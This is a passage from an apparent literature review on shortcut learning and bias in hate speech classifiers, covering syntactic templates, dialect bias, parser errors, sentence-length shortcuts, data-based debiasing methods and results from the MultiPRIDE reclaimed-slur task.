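The varied set also posed a different task, because its negative examples were almost all abuse aimed at something other than an identity group, while those in the training data were harmless. Parent and colleagues therefore replaced the varied set's negative examples with 403 harmless tweets and ran the test again. Naive Bayes improved by about one point, but the support vector machine fell to 51.80 and the random forest to 44.13. Parent and colleagues concluded that the search had given the dataset a syntactic bias.

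The scores show that the classifiers generalise badly, but they are weak evidence that syntax is the reason. Parent and colleagues name the classifiers and the software library, scikit-learn, but not the input features. If the input was word counts, as is usual for such classifiers, none of the three could tell whether "Muslims" was a subject or an object, and the drop would have to come from vocabulary. Vocabulary is a likely cause in any case, because the search required every training tweet to contain one of a few group names and a negative verb, while the varied tweets need not contain either. The scores recovered when Parent and colleagues added some of the varied tweets to the training data, but this would also close a gap in vocabulary. They also point out that different teams annotated the datasets, probably with different definitions.

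The construction also could not have served as a shortcut within this training set. The same search produced the hateful and the harmless tweets, so it occurs in both classes and does not help predict the label. This is a strength of the dataset. In the example about tea, the 0.97 came from taking the harmless posts from another source. If they had come from the same search, "Muslims" would have been a subject in all of them, and the relation would have left the odds unchanged. The danger arises when somebody adds ordinary harmless tweets to a collection like this one, much as Narang and Brew combined two collections to make their data more realistic.

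A cleaner test would change the construction but keep the target and nearly the same vocabulary. For example, "[Group] bungle everything" could become "Everything gets bungled by [group]". A classifier that flags the active version but misses the passive one depends on the construction, or at least on word order.

### Part-of-speech templates in language models

Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, looked for structural shortcuts in large language models that receive plain text and no parse. They define a syntactic template as a sequence of part-of-speech tags that occurs often in the training data. "Where is Paris located?", for example, has the template adverb, verb, proper noun, past participle. A template τ can act as a shortcut to a domain d, such as geography, if it is much more common there than in the data as a whole:

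P(τ | d) ≫ P(τ)

A model might then base its answer mostly on the template and little on the question's meaning. In the study's opening example, a model answers "France" to "Where is Paris located?" and also to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same part-of-speech tags but makes no sense.

Shaib and colleagues deliberately created such a link in their main experiment. They took facts from Wikipedia about places, people, organisations and creative works, and gave each type of fact its own template. A fact about a country, for example, took the form "[subject] is generally understood to have a fundamental association with [object]". They fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo 2, an open language model, on 21,606 such sentences and measured how often each model supplied the right object.

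They tested five versions of each template. "In-domain" means that the fact appears in the template it had in training, and "cross-domain" means that it appears in the template of another type of fact. The examples use the question about Paris to show what each version changes:

| Version | Example | 1B model: in-domain / cross-domain | 7B model | 13B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Where is Paris located? | 0.93 / 0.42 | 0.92 / 0.51 | 0.94 / 0.40 |
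| Synonyms, same tags | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | 0.91 / 0.40 | 0.91 / 0.43 | 0.93 / 0.42 |
| Antonyms, same tags | Where is Paris undefined? | 0.90 / 0.41 | 0.90 / 0.49 | 0.93 / 0.56 |
| Random words, same tags | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | 0.24 / 0.25 | 0.22 / 0.27 | 0.13 / 0.24 |
| Paraphrase, other tags | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | 0.53 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.63 | 0.84 / 0.50 |

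Moving a fact to another template lowered the 1B model's score by 51 points, the 7B model's by 41 and the 13B model's by 54, so larger models were not consistently more robust. Using antonyms in the familiar template barely lowered scores, even though antonyms change or destroy the meaning. Shaib and colleagues take this as a sign that syntax can override meaning.

The row with random words does not fit that account. If the tag sequence triggered the answer, random words with the same tags should have triggered it too, but those scores were between 0.13 and 0.24. By Shaib and colleagues' criteria, a model that relies on syntax scores high on both antonyms and random words, and a model that relies on particular words scores low on both. OLMo 2 fit neither pattern, so it may have learned something between the two, such as a fluent sentence frame with its function words. The antonym version,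 "Where is Paris undefined?", keeps "where is", while the random-word version keeps only "Paris".

Shaib and colleagues also wrote every template as a neutral statement of association, so that the wording would give no hint of the domain. If the data contain both a person's birthplace and occupation, the template is then the only clue to which one completes the sentence, and a model has to follow it to fit the training data. The result shows that models can learn a link between sentence form and topic when the data make it useful, but not that they would use this link if a better rule were available.

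Shaib and colleagues also tested models on existing tasks, including Sentiment140, a collection of tweets labelled for sentiment. Here the template is the wording of the instruction that accompanies the tweet. OLMo-2-7B, which had trained on this task, scored 0.85 in-domain and 0.48 cross-domain in the version with synonyms. With random words, it scored 0.15 in-domain and 0.14 cross-domain.

The researchers' method of sorting the prompts probably exaggerates this drop. They could not trace which templates a model had seen with which examples, so they counted a prompt as in-domain if the model answered its exact version correctly, and as cross-domain if it did not. If some prompts are harder for a model than others, for whatever reason, it will tend to fail the harder ones again when a few words change to synonyms, so its results would show a drop even if syntax played no part.

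The samples also seem small. All four in-domain scores of Llama 4 Maverick on Sentiment140 (0.33, 0.67, 0.83 and 0.50) are multiples of one sixth, as they would be with six prompts. The model's score with synonyms was 0.33 in both conditions. GPT-4o's score fell from 0.69 to 0.36, but Shaib and colleagues call the results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative, because nobody outside the companies can confirm what those models trained on.

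This study is useful for hate speech detection because it shows that a model can learn sentence form from plain text, so a classifier without a parser may still learn structural shortcuts. Adding a parser could make them easier to learn, because a constituency tree explicitly contains part-of-speech tags and DepGCN adds a tag to each word's starting vector. Shaib and colleagues did not test either kind of parser-based model.

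### Grammar as a sign of who is speaking

Among these shortcuts, relying on dialect does the most direct social harm. African American English has grammatical rules that other American dialects lack. Its speakers can leave out "is" or "are", as in "he woke" for "he is woke", an example from *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing* (2017). Not all African Americans use the dialect, and some of its users are not African American, but its grammar is still a good clue to a writer's community.

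In *Twitter Universal Dependency Parsing for African-American and Mainstream American English*, Blodgett, Wei and O'Connor (2018) give an idea of how well syntax signals dialect. They parsed 500 tweets by hand, 250 in African American English and 250 in mainstream American English, as estimated by a statistical model. They then counted seven grammatical features of African American English and found 71 instances in the African American English tweets and one in the others. The dropped "is" or "are" accounted for 44 of the 71, and the habitual "be", as in "you don't be around", for ten.

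A correct parse makes a missing "is" easy to detect. The word "woke" has links to both "he" and "is" in "he is woke", but only to "he" in "he woke". If annotators judge a dialect that omits "is" too harshly, a classifier can learn to associate the missing link with abuse.

### How parsers handle the dialect

An incorrect parse causes other problems. Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, found that Google's SyntaxNet parser had an accuracy of 80.4% on tweets in white-aligned English and 64.0% on tweets in African American English. The 2018 study trained two further parsers on standard English and tried several ways of adapting them. The figures are the percentage of words for which the parser found both the right governing word and the right label:

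| Parser and adaptation | African American English | Mainstream English | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| UDPipe, general tagger | 43.0 | 57.0 | 14.0 |
| UDPipe, tagger built for Twitter | 50.2 | 56.1 | 5.9 |
| The same, with Twitter word vectors and synthetic data | 59.9 | 68.1 | 8.2 |
| Deep Biaffine, with the same additions | 59.9 | 70.8 | 10.9 |

The synthetic data imitated features of Twitter and of the dialect, for instance by deleting "is" from standard sentences. Adding this data and the word vectors raised accuracy on both sets of tweets, but it also widened UDPipe's gap between the two sets, which surprised the researchers. Both parsers did much worse on either set of tweets than on the standard English test data, where they reach 80% or more.

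Some of the errors affect the links that the argument from relations depends on. The adapted UDPipe found 83.5% of the links between a verb and its object in mainstream tweets and 72.8% in African American English tweets. A detector that looks for a group as the object of "hate" would therefore miss that relation more often in African American English. Dialect spellings such as "dat" and "iont" ("I don't") also contribute to the errors. UDPipe correctly attached only 13 of 80 such spellings with the general tagger, and 49 with the Twitter tagger.

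Parser errors can also become a shortcut. In "He claim he in love llh", where "llh" is an internet expression similar to "lol", a parser attached the second "he" to "llh" instead of "love". If a parser makes such mistakes regularly, and mostly on one dialect, the faulty trees identify the dialect as reliably as its real grammar does, and a classifier can learn to associate them with abuse. Parsers built on transformers trained on many tweets have since narrowed the accuracy gap between dialects considerably, which reduces this risk but not the risk from correct parses. The two parsing studies measure errors in trees but don't test how those errors affect hate speech detectors.

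### Swear words matter more than grammar, at least for BERT

The best evidence against the dialect route comes from *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias* (Harris, Halevy and colleagues, 2022). They trained one BERT classifier on the Davidson data and another on the Founta data, then applied both to 50,000 tweets that were very probably in African American English. These had no hate speech labels, but Harris and colleagues assumed that few were hateful because the tweets were still online on a moderated platform.

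To measure the effect of word choice, they took about 6,000 tweets with swear words and replaced each swear word with a milder word of similar meaning:

| Classifier and label | Original tweets | Swear words replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson: hate speech | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Davidson: offensive | 96.2% | 64.1% |
| Founta: hate speech | 27.9% | 5.5% |
| Founta: abusive | 67.8% | 51.0% |

Harris and colleagues summarise this as a reduction of roughly 20 to 30%, meaning percentage points. The share of tweets given either toxic label fell further, by 33 points for the Davidson classifier and 39 for the Founta classifier.

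Some of this is not bias. In the Davidson data, "offensive" means that a tweet contains offensive words, so a tweet without its swear word arguably should lose the label. The drop in hate speech from 27.9% to 5.5% is harder to defend, because changing "my [slur]" to "my man" does not remove a tweet's hatred of a group.

To test grammar, Harris and colleagues listed words and phrases typical of the dialect in four categories and checked whether tweets that contained them received toxic labels more often:

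| Tweets | Number | Davidson: offensive | Founta: abusive | Founta: hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50,000 | 28.5% | 19.9% | 5.4% |
| Auxiliary verbs, such as "finna" | 4,169 | 28.3% | 20.7% | 5.6% |
| Aspectual markers, such as "he be" | 1,211 | 27.9% | 21.5% | 5.3% |
| Preverbal markers, such as "ain't" | 1,893 | 28.7% | 21.7% | 5.5% |
| Syntactic patterns, such as "don't never" | 138 | 25.4% | 20.3% | 2.2% |

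The categories barely differ from the full set. A share of 28% measured on 1,211 tweets has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so most of the differences could be due to chance. For the category with 138 tweets, the standard error is nearly four points, and Harris and colleagues draw no conclusion from it.

The design weakens this comparison, however. All 50,000 tweets are probably in the dialect, so it compares tweets that contain a listed phrase with other tweets in the same dialect, many of which must have dialect grammar too. The lists cannot detect a missing word, so they do not cover the dropped "is" or "are", which made up more than half of the features in the hand-parsed tweets. A few entries also combine a verb with an insult or a reclaimed slur, which mixes grammar with word choice.

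Something besides swear words was raising the scores. After the replacement, the Davidson classifier still labeled 66% of the tweets toxic, compared with 29% of the full set. Harris and colleagues checked 50 reworded tweets by hand and found that 78% had lost all their swear words and kept their meaning. Even if the classifier flagged all of the other 22%, it must still have flagged 44 of the remaining 78, or 56% of the properly reworded tweets. For the Founta classifier, the same calculation gives 44%. Other vocabulary, spelling, topic and grammar are all possible causes.

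Bose, Pandey and Fund, in *[Re] Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, repeated the swear-word experiment in 2023. Harris and colleagues had not published their code, so the replication followed the written description and used its own dictionary of replacements. Toxic labels again became less common, but the size of the effect depended heavily on the dictionary, so the 20 to 30 points are a rough figure. The replication did not cover grammar, so the finding that grammar matters little still rests on one study.

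A study using a different method also found that words had the larger role. *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (Resende, Nery and colleagues, 2024) regressed the scores of several toxicity and sentiment programs on counts of dialect expressions, swear words, parts of speech and other features. The study scaled each count from 0 to 1, so a coefficient is the predicted change in score from the lowest count in the data to the highest. On 500 tweets, the coefficient for swear words was 0.86 for Perspective and 0.95 for Detoxify, an open toxicity classifier, compared with 0.22 and 0.18 for dialect expressions. Only two part-of-speech counts mattered on the tweets, and none did on YouTube reviews or recorded interviews.

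But grammar had some relevance on Twitter. For Detoxify, the number of determiners had a coefficient of 0.34, higher than the coefficient for dialect expressions. Determiner counts are a crude measure of syntax because they don't capture word order or the links between words, and they may simply reflect subject matter.

Resende and colleagues also ran their analysis without any utterances that contained swear words, and the results hardly changed. Dialect expressions still raised scores. This is compatible with the large effect Harris and colleagues found when they changed the swear words in tweets, because swear words and dialect expressions can each affect scores. Both effects come from vocabulary, which agrees with the view in *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) that people and classifiers mistake this dialect for toxic language mainly because of its words and suffixes.

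For classifiers that read plain text, then, dialect bias seems to come mostly from vocabulary. This may not hold for a classifier with a parser, because the parser supplies a tree in which the verb's link is missing, whereas BERT has to infer the missing verb from the text. A fair test would run DepGCN or KERM-HATE on pairs such as "he is happy" and "he happy", which contain no offensive words and differ only in whether the verb is present.

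### Sentence length and the size of the tree

A graph classifier can also learn from the size of the parse. Suppose one entry in the word vectors is high for one word in ten, regardless of meaning. Max pooling keeps the highest value of that entry in the sentence. The chance that at least one word has a high value is 41% in a five-word sentence (1 − 0.9⁵) and 88% in a twenty-word sentence (1 − 0.9²⁰). The pooled vector therefore contains information about length even if no part of the network computes it. KERMIT adds up the vectors of all the fragments in a tree, so a larger tree generally gives a vector with a larger norm.

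If abusive tweets in a collection tend to be shorter than harmless ones, length predicts the label. A classifier could then flag "I am a gay man" for being short as well as for containing "gay".

*GOOD* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2022) tested graph networks on changes of this type. Its benchmark covers molecules, images and several other kinds of graph, and includes a dataset of sentences labelled as positive or negative. According to *Score-based Conditional Out-of-Distribution Augmentation for Graph Covariate Shift* (2024), each sentence in that dataset becomes a grammar tree with words as nodes and word vectors as their features. This is close to DepGCN's input. Length should not determine whether a sentence is positive, so a network that depends on length has learned something wrong.

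Gui and colleagues distinguish two changes between training and test data. In a covariate shift, the inputs change but their relation to the labels stays the same. For the sentence graphs, the training set has trees of 1 to 7 words and the test set has trees of 15 to 56. In a concept shift, a link between length and label holds in the training data and changes in the test data. The researchers create it by selecting sentences, so that, for example, most sentences of a certain length in the training set are positive. With standard training, accuracy was as follows:

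| Type of shift | Test sentences like the training data | Shifted test sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate: longer sentences | 89.82% | 77.76% |
| Concept: length tied to a different label | 94.43% | 67.26% |

The covariate result is not evidence of a shortcut, because length does not predict the label in that training set. Long sentences are probably harder to classify anyway, since they have more room for contrasts and negations, and a network trained only on trees of up to seven words has had few examples of either.

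The concept result is much better evidence. The network reached 94% when length helped to predict the label and lost 27 points when the link between length and label changed. The words still carried the sentiment, so the network could have learned to ignore length, but it evidently relied on length heavily. The two training sets contain different sentences, so the difference between 94% and 90% only roughly measures how much length helped.

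Gui and colleagues compared ten training methods but did not compare a graph network with a model that reads the words in order. A BiLSTM can also represent sentence length, and its performance might have dropped just as much. The experiment shows that a classifier with a parse can learn a structural shortcut, but not whether the parse made this more likely.

In *Discovering Invariant Rationales for Graph Neural Networks*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2022) explain why graph networks learn such rules and propose a remedy called DIR. Each of their artificial graphs consists of a small pattern, such as a house shape, attached to a larger base, such as a tree or a wheel. Only the pattern determines the label, but in training each pattern usually comes with the same base. If the usual combination makes up 90% of training cases, a classifier that uses only the base is right 90% of the time in training,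 but only a third of the time on test data that combine three patterns and three bases at random.

DIR trains a network to divide each graph into a part that should decide the label and a remainder. It then swaps in remainders from other graphs and looks for a division that keeps the errors low and even:

loss = mean error over the swaps + λ × variance of the error over the swaps

A classifier that depends on the base does well with some swaps and badly with others, so the variance term penalises it, with a strength set by λ.

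Wu and colleagues also applied DIR to sentiment graphs made from sentences. Predictions based only on the part of each graph that DIR had set aside as irrelevant had a score of 0.265, compared with 0.693 for uniform guessing. The score appears to measure uncertainty, since 0.693 is ln 2, the entropy of an even choice between two classes. A score of 0.265 corresponds to a prediction of about 93% for one class. The part set aside thus still led to confident predictions, as it would if it contained shortcuts. But that part includes words as well as links, so the result does not separate structural shortcuts from lexical ones. For example, the network could be relying on the name of a popular actor mentioned in a film review.

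### Which routes the evidence covers

Of these routes, only the one through length has been clearly demonstrated in a classifier that uses a parse, and that classifier predicted sentiment. The studies of search by construction, part-of-speech templates and dialect bias tested classifiers or language models without a parser. The evidence about parsers on dialect covers only their parsing accuracy, not its effect on hate speech labels.

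Researchers could test a dataset for structural shortcuts by removing the words and training a classifier on the parse trees alone. If it predicts "hateful" no better than always guessing the most common label would, the trees offer little to exploit on their own. If it does clearly better, sentence structure predicts the label in that dataset, and a detector given the parse could use structure as a shortcut in addition to words.

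## Whether changing the data does more than changing the encoder

Lexical and structural shortcuts both come from skewed training data, so changing the data, or how a classifier learns from it, may be more effective than adding a parse. Dixon and colleagues had already reduced identity-term bias by adding harmless text to the training data.

### Filtering tweets and discounting trigger words

In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared several such remedies using RoBERTa-large and the Founta data, merging abusive and hateful tweets into one toxic class. They measured false positive rates separately for tweets with identity terms, tweets with slurs or other possibly offensive names for groups, and tweets with ordinary swear words.

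One remedy discounts words already known to cause trouble. A simple classifier sees only how often trigger words occur, and RoBERTa learns as its partner:

combined prediction = softmax( log p + g · log b )

Here p contains RoBERTa's probabilities, b contains the simple classifier's, and g is a learned weight for how much to trust the simple classifier. If g is 1, the simple classifier gives a toxic tweet a 0.9 probability of being toxic, and RoBERTa is undecided at 0.5, the combined prediction is 0.9. The error is then small, so RoBERTa gains little by also learning to rely on the word. After training, only RoBERTa is used.

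The other remedies keep only a third of the training tweets and choose them without a word list. AFLite removes tweets that simple linear classifiers get right. DataMaps tracks RoBERTa's confidence in the correct label during training and uses it to sort tweets into easy, hard and ambiguous ones. A random third of the tweets serves as a control, as trivial trees do for a parser.

| Training | Accuracy | False positives: identity terms | Slurs | Swear words |
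|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tweets | 94.2% | 10.2% | 85.7% | 64.7% |
| Swear words discounted | 89.7% | 14.0% | 85.7% | 43.7% |
| All trigger words discounted | 90.4% | 11.2% | 71.4% | 44.6% |
| Random third | 94.1% | 9.3% | 83.3% | 67.2% |
| AFLite | 93.9% | 11.3% | 85.7% | 68.0% |
| Ambiguous third | 94.3% | 7.4% | 85.7% | 64.4% |
| Hard third | 94.5% | 6.3% | 85.7% | 62.0% |
| Easy third | 94.0% | 5.9% | 83.3% | 60.3% |

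RoBERTa trained on all the tweets flagged 10.2% of harmless tweets with identity terms. The published accuracy and F1 imply that it flagged roughly 5% of harmless tweets overall, so identity-term bias was about five percentage points. Training on the hard third lowered the 10.2% to 6.3% and the bias to about two points, with no loss of accuracy. Training on a random third made little difference, so the benefit came from the choice of tweets. But the test set has only 602 tweets with identity terms, some of them toxic, so the improvement amounts to at most 24 tweets.

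Discounting trigger words did not reduce reliance on identity terms. In these data, identity terms have a correlation of only 0.04 with the toxic label, compared with 0.67 for swear words, so the simple classifier had little correlation to discount.

No remedy helped much with slurs. The rates in that column are consistent with only 14 harmless tweets containing slurs, of which RoBERTa flagged 12 in most versions and 10 in the best. Since 553 test tweets contain a slur, annotators must have labelled about 97% of them toxic. A filter can only remove tweets, so it cannot supply the harmless uses of slurs that these data lack.

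Identity terms correlated more strongly with toxicity in the easy third than in the full data (0.08 against 0.04), yet the classifier trained on the easy third had the lowest false positive rate on tweets containing those terms. A dataset's correlations can therefore be a poor guide to how a classifier trained on it will behave. The classifier's F1 on those tweets also fell, from 89.8 to 86.8, so it must have missed more of the toxic ones.

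Zhou and colleagues also tried the Davidson data, on which several of the syntactic models were tested. Filtering failed because 83% of the tweets are toxic when offensive tweets count as toxic, and the easy part was 99.7% toxic. Discounting trigger words raised the false positive rate on identity terms from 25.0% to 28.6% and lowered the rate on slurs from 57.1% to 42.9%. Those figures fit a change from 7 to 8 tweets out of 28 for identity terms and from 4 to 3 out of 7 for slurs. A test set with so few harmless examples can hardly measure false positives, whatever the encoder.

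### Correcting the labels

Zhou and colleagues got their best results on dialect bias by relabelling. They had GPT-3, an early large language model, rewrite tweets in African American English as white-aligned English. If a tweet was labelled toxic but a classifier rated the rewritten version harmless, they changed the label. They changed the labels of 954 of the 8,260 toxic tweets in the dialect, and in a sample of 50, they agreed with 84% of the changes.

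Relabelling lowered the false positive rate on the dialect from 16.8% to 12.7%, and training on the hard third lowered it to 13.7%. Relabelling had a larger advantage on tweets by authors whose race was known. The classifier trained on the original labels flagged 12.6% of tweets by African American authors and 7.2% of those by white authors, a gap of 5.4 points. Relabelling cut the gap to 3.7 points, while training on the hard third cut it only to 5.3.

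These results support the view that bad labels cause part of the problem, but they concern only dialect. Zhou and colleagues point out that the method doesn't work for identity terms, because replacing one group's name with another changes what the tweet means. People would have to reread the tweets instead. Zhou and colleagues also warn against using the GPT-3 version in practice, since the model had probably seen little of the dialect.

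### Penalising the weight of group names

Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, left the data alone and changed what BERT was rewarded for. They added a penalty to the training loss:

loss = ordinary loss + α × Σ φ(w)², summed over the group names w in the post

The importance φ(w) is the change in the classifier's score when the word is blanked out, averaged over many versions of the post in which a language model has replaced the nearby words. If "gay" raises the score whatever surrounds it, φ and the penalty are large, but most of the effect averages out if the word raises the score only next to certain others. BERT can therefore still learn that a group's name together with a threat is hateful, but it is penalized for treating the name alone as evidence.

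The penalty directly discourages the classifier from relying on a group name by itself, which nothing in DepGCN's training does, and it needs no parser. Kennedy and colleagues trained on posts from Gab and Stormfront, two sites with a lot of hate speech, then tested out of distribution on New York Times text containing group names. False alarms fell, and performance on the original kind of posts stayed the same or improved. However, newspaper prose is an easier test than a forum where people joke with reclaimed slurs, and the method needs a list of group names in advance.

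A related approach replaces the fixed penalty with an adversary, a second network trained to recover unwanted information from the classifier's vectors, and trains the classifier to prevent this. Schäfer, Heid and Klinger (2024) used this approach in *Hierarchical Adversarial Correction to Mitigate Identity Term Bias in Toxicity Detection* to hide which group a post targets while keeping broader information, such as whether the target is a religious group. They report better generalisation to groups absent from the training data and no loss in detection.

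### Teaching structure through examples

A parse can also help without being an input to the classifier. Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, suspected that BERT fails on HANS because its training data contain too few examples that require the grammar it has learned. They swapped the subject and object in sentences from MNLI and added the results as new training pairs. For example, "The lawyer thanked the nurse" does not entail "The nurse thanked the lawyer". A program needs a parse to find the subject and object, but BERT receives only plain text.

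About 1,200 such pairs, or 0.3% of the training set, were enough to raise accuracy from 28% to 73% on the HANS pairs where word overlap suggests the wrong answer. Accuracy on MNLI did not change. Accuracy fell on the pairs where overlap suggests the right answer, as expected if BERT has stopped relying on overlap. Pairs with randomly shuffled words brought no improvement, so the gain came from the grammatical contrast. This fits Warstadt and colleagues' finding that a pretrained model needs only a few sentences on which two rules give different answers.

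In hate speech detection, the closest experiment is the last one by Parent and colleagues, whose classifiers had learned from tweets with a single construction and did badly on more varied ones. They mixed some of the varied tweets into the training set and tested on the rest:

| Classifier | F1 without varied tweets | F1 with varied tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 53.21 | 64.54 |
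| Random forest | 51.30 | 71.23 |
| Naive Bayes | 58.63 | 71.36 |

Parent and colleagues say the recovery confirms that the original search had caused a syntactic bias. But the added tweets closed the gap in vocabulary and also supplied a category that the original training set lacked, abuse aimed at something other than an identity group, which makes up 49% of the varied set. Either change could account for gains of 11 to 20 points.

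### A grammar of hate speech

Calabrese, Sherborne and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection*, went furthest in building structure into the data. Their grammar describes the roles phrases play in a hateful post, such as target, threat or dehumanising comparison, rather than subjects and objects. The phrases came from PLEAD, a set of 3,535 English posts in which annotators had marked these roles.

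In the grammar, a post consists of some harmless context followed by targets, expressions about them, or both. The expressions include threats, insults and a "negative stance", such as "these claims are not true", which turns a post quoting an insult into an objection to it. A program combined the phrases so that every target occurs equally often in every class and equally often with every expression. For instance, it used each pairing of 40 protected groups with 20 kinds of dehumanising comparison 16 times, which gives 12,800 posts.

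A threat against a protected group is normally hateful, so to keep the classes balanced, the program also made harmless posts with the same elements. It did this by adding a negative stance or by directing the threat at something unprotected in a side remark. Two language models then wrote the combinations out as 364,261 posts. Many are deliberately implausible, because only implausible combinations can break the link between a group and the stereotypes about it.

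In such data, a group's name is equally common in all classes, so naive Bayes could learn nothing from it because it doesn't change the odds. A classifier has to use the combination of roles, which is what supporters of parsing want.

Calabrese and colleagues first checked whether language models already recognise a role regardless of context. They trained Gemma 2, an open model with nine billion parameters, to mark threats in the real posts. It scored 73.8 on other real posts but 56.6 on the balanced ones, mostly because it missed familiar threats aimed at unfamiliar targets. For example, it marked "should be shot" in a post about lesbians but missed it in one about Indigenous Australians. When trained on balanced posts, the same model scored 76.1 on balanced posts and 73.0 on real ones.

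The out-of-distribution test uses eight sets of about 1,000 posts or more, written with new phrases or new combinations. Each figure below is a micro F1 for choosing among five classes, one harmless and four hateful. The total training data stayed the same size while the share of balanced posts varied. "With roles" means the model marks the phrases first and a fixed rule then derives the class.

| Model | Real posts only | 75% balanced | 90% balanced | 100% balanced |
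|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, class only | 46.2 | 49.2 | 51.5 | 41.9 |
| Gemma 2, with roles | 46.9 | 50.3 | 50.5 | 46.8 |
| Llama 3.1, class only | 46.8 | 49.5 | 47.1 | 43.0 |
| Llama 3.1, with roles | 46.5 | 49.0 | 48.0 | 47.2 |

At 75%, balanced data improved every model, but only by about three points. Part of that gain may come from familiarity with style, because the same two language models wrote both the balanced training posts and the test posts. Synthetic posts that kept the original skew would have been a better control than real ones. The test labels are also imperfect, since an expert agreed with the labels on only 76% of a sample.

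When 75% of the training data was balanced, the models that marked roles lost less than two points on real posts, while those that chose only a class lost 12 points. Calabrese and colleagues explain that a model that judges a post as a whole learns little from balanced posts, because no single phrase predicts the class any more. A model that marks the roles still has something consistent to learn.

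The two tests most relevant to false alarms contain only harmless posts, in which somebody rejects a hateful statement. After training on balanced data, the models that marked roles did worse on these tests, because they had become better at spotting insults in new contexts and the fixed rule counted some of these as hate. The models that chose only a class improved. Balanced data thus made classifiers better at recognising attacks on unfamiliar groups, but did not reliably reduce false alarms on posts that quote an attack to object to it.

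### Language models and reclaimed slurs

Large language models can classify posts from an instruction alone, without training on labelled hate speech, but Jin and colleagues found that the name of a group shifted Llama Guard's scores too. In the test by Calabrese and colleagues, the instruction-following versions of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 scored only 16.9 and 9.6 without further training, although the test required choosing among four kinds of hate, which is harder than a yes-or-no decision.

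*MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026* (Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition on reclaimed slurs held in early 2026. Nineteen teams had to decide whether a term connected with LGBTQ+ people was used in a reclaimed way. The data contain 4,983 posts in Italian, Spanish and English. The "not reclaimed" label covers both neutral and hostile uses, so the scores don't measure false alarms by a hate speech detector. But a system that does well could prevent some of them.

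MultiPRIDE is also the rare case in which systems with and without grammatical features competed on the same posts. Rajabi, Ghavidel and Ghahremani (2026), in *Ghavidel-Rajabi at MultiPRIDE*, joined BERT to a set of measurements that included parts of speech and syntactic depth from a parser. Damo and Ocampo (2026), in *HateItOff at MultiPRIDE*, added counts of pronouns and verbs but no tree. Crescenzi, Muti and Nozza (2026), in *MilaNLP at MultiPRIDE*, used logistic regression on short runs of words and letters, with no grammar and no neural network. These are the best macro F1 scores for each type of system on the text alone:

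| System | Italian | Spanish | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' baseline, a BERT-type model | 0.873 | 0.700 | 0.576 |
| BERT with features partly from a parse | 0.898 | 0.696 | 0.546 |
| BERT with pronoun and verb counts | 0.881 | 0.737 | not entered |
| Runs of words and letters | 0.896 | not entered | not entered |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku with a database of reclaimed terms | 0.790 | 0.712 | 0.642 |
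| Best entry of any kind | 0.898 | 0.778 | 0.642 |

The system with parse features scored highest in Italian, 0.002 above a system that only counted sequences of words and letters. It fell below the baseline in the other two languages. Its most useful Italian features were the length of the text, the number of characters and the output of a hate speech detector, none of which needs a parse. Rajabi and colleagues take the importance of length as a sign that Italians reclaim slurs in long "manifestos". But a feature's importance doesn't show whether longer tweets were more or less likely to be labelled as reclaimed, and Crescenzi and colleagues found that the reclaimed tweets in the training data were shorter. In either case, the system was using length, a structural shortcut.

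A classifier can also score well on the Italian data by using lexical shortcuts. In the test set, "trans" occurred in 451 tweets labelled "not reclaimed" and 5 labelled "reclaimed", while one variant spelling of a slur occurred 32 times, always in tweets labelled "reclaimed". Ferrando and colleagues warn of a further bias, because they searched for words such as "pride" and "rainbow" to find reclaimed uses. A high score on such data is little evidence that a system has learned how speakers use a slur.

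English was harder than Italian, and its labels were less reliable. Agreement among annotators was 0.16 for English and 0.60 for Italian, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A system that always answered "not reclaimed" would score about 0.48. The English version of Rajabi and colleagues' system relied on first-person pronouns and found only 10% of the reclaimed uses. It confused people who call themselves a [slur] with people who report that somebody called them one. Rajabi and colleagues suggest fixing this by identifying who does what to whom. This repeats the argument from relations, which their system did not test because it reduced the parse to counts and ratios.

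Language models had mixed results. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, won in English but scored well below the baseline in Italian. On validation tweets, Crescenzi and colleagues prompted a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen, which labeled 216 of 218 tweets as reclaimed. A seven-billion-parameter version that also saw users' profiles scored 0.43, against 0.96 for their system based on word and character n-grams. Results from models this small are weak evidence of what the strongest models can do, and the n-gram system had the advantage of being trained on the competition's data.

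Information about the speaker often made classification worse, though it might seem more useful than grammar because reclaiming a slur depends on belonging to the group. More than half of the systems entered both with and without the authors' profiles did worse with them. Many profiles contain only a city or a hobby. Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026), in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, trained a separate network to estimate whether an author was close to the LGBTQ+ community. Adding it did not improve the results, with an F1 of 0.88 with the network and 0.90 without it in Italian, and 0.64 with it and 0.67 without it in Spanish.

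No published study seems to have given a large language model an explicit parse of a post and measured false alarms on identity terms or reclaimed slurs. The nearest evidence comes from the work on aspect-based sentiment analysis with GPT-4o-mini.

### How these remedies compare with a parse

Few studies use the same posts and the same measure to compare adding a parse with changing the data or training, and apparently none does so for false alarms on identity terms. Zhou and colleagues and the KERM-HATE study both used the Founta data, but the KERM-HATE study reported accuracy and F1 over all tweets.

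Results on HANS are easier to compare because researchers trained every model on MNLI. SPINN's parse trees helped little on HANS, and giving BERT a graph of the sentence's meaning slightly lowered its accuracy. But adding the training pairs with subject and object swapped greatly improved BERT's accuracy.

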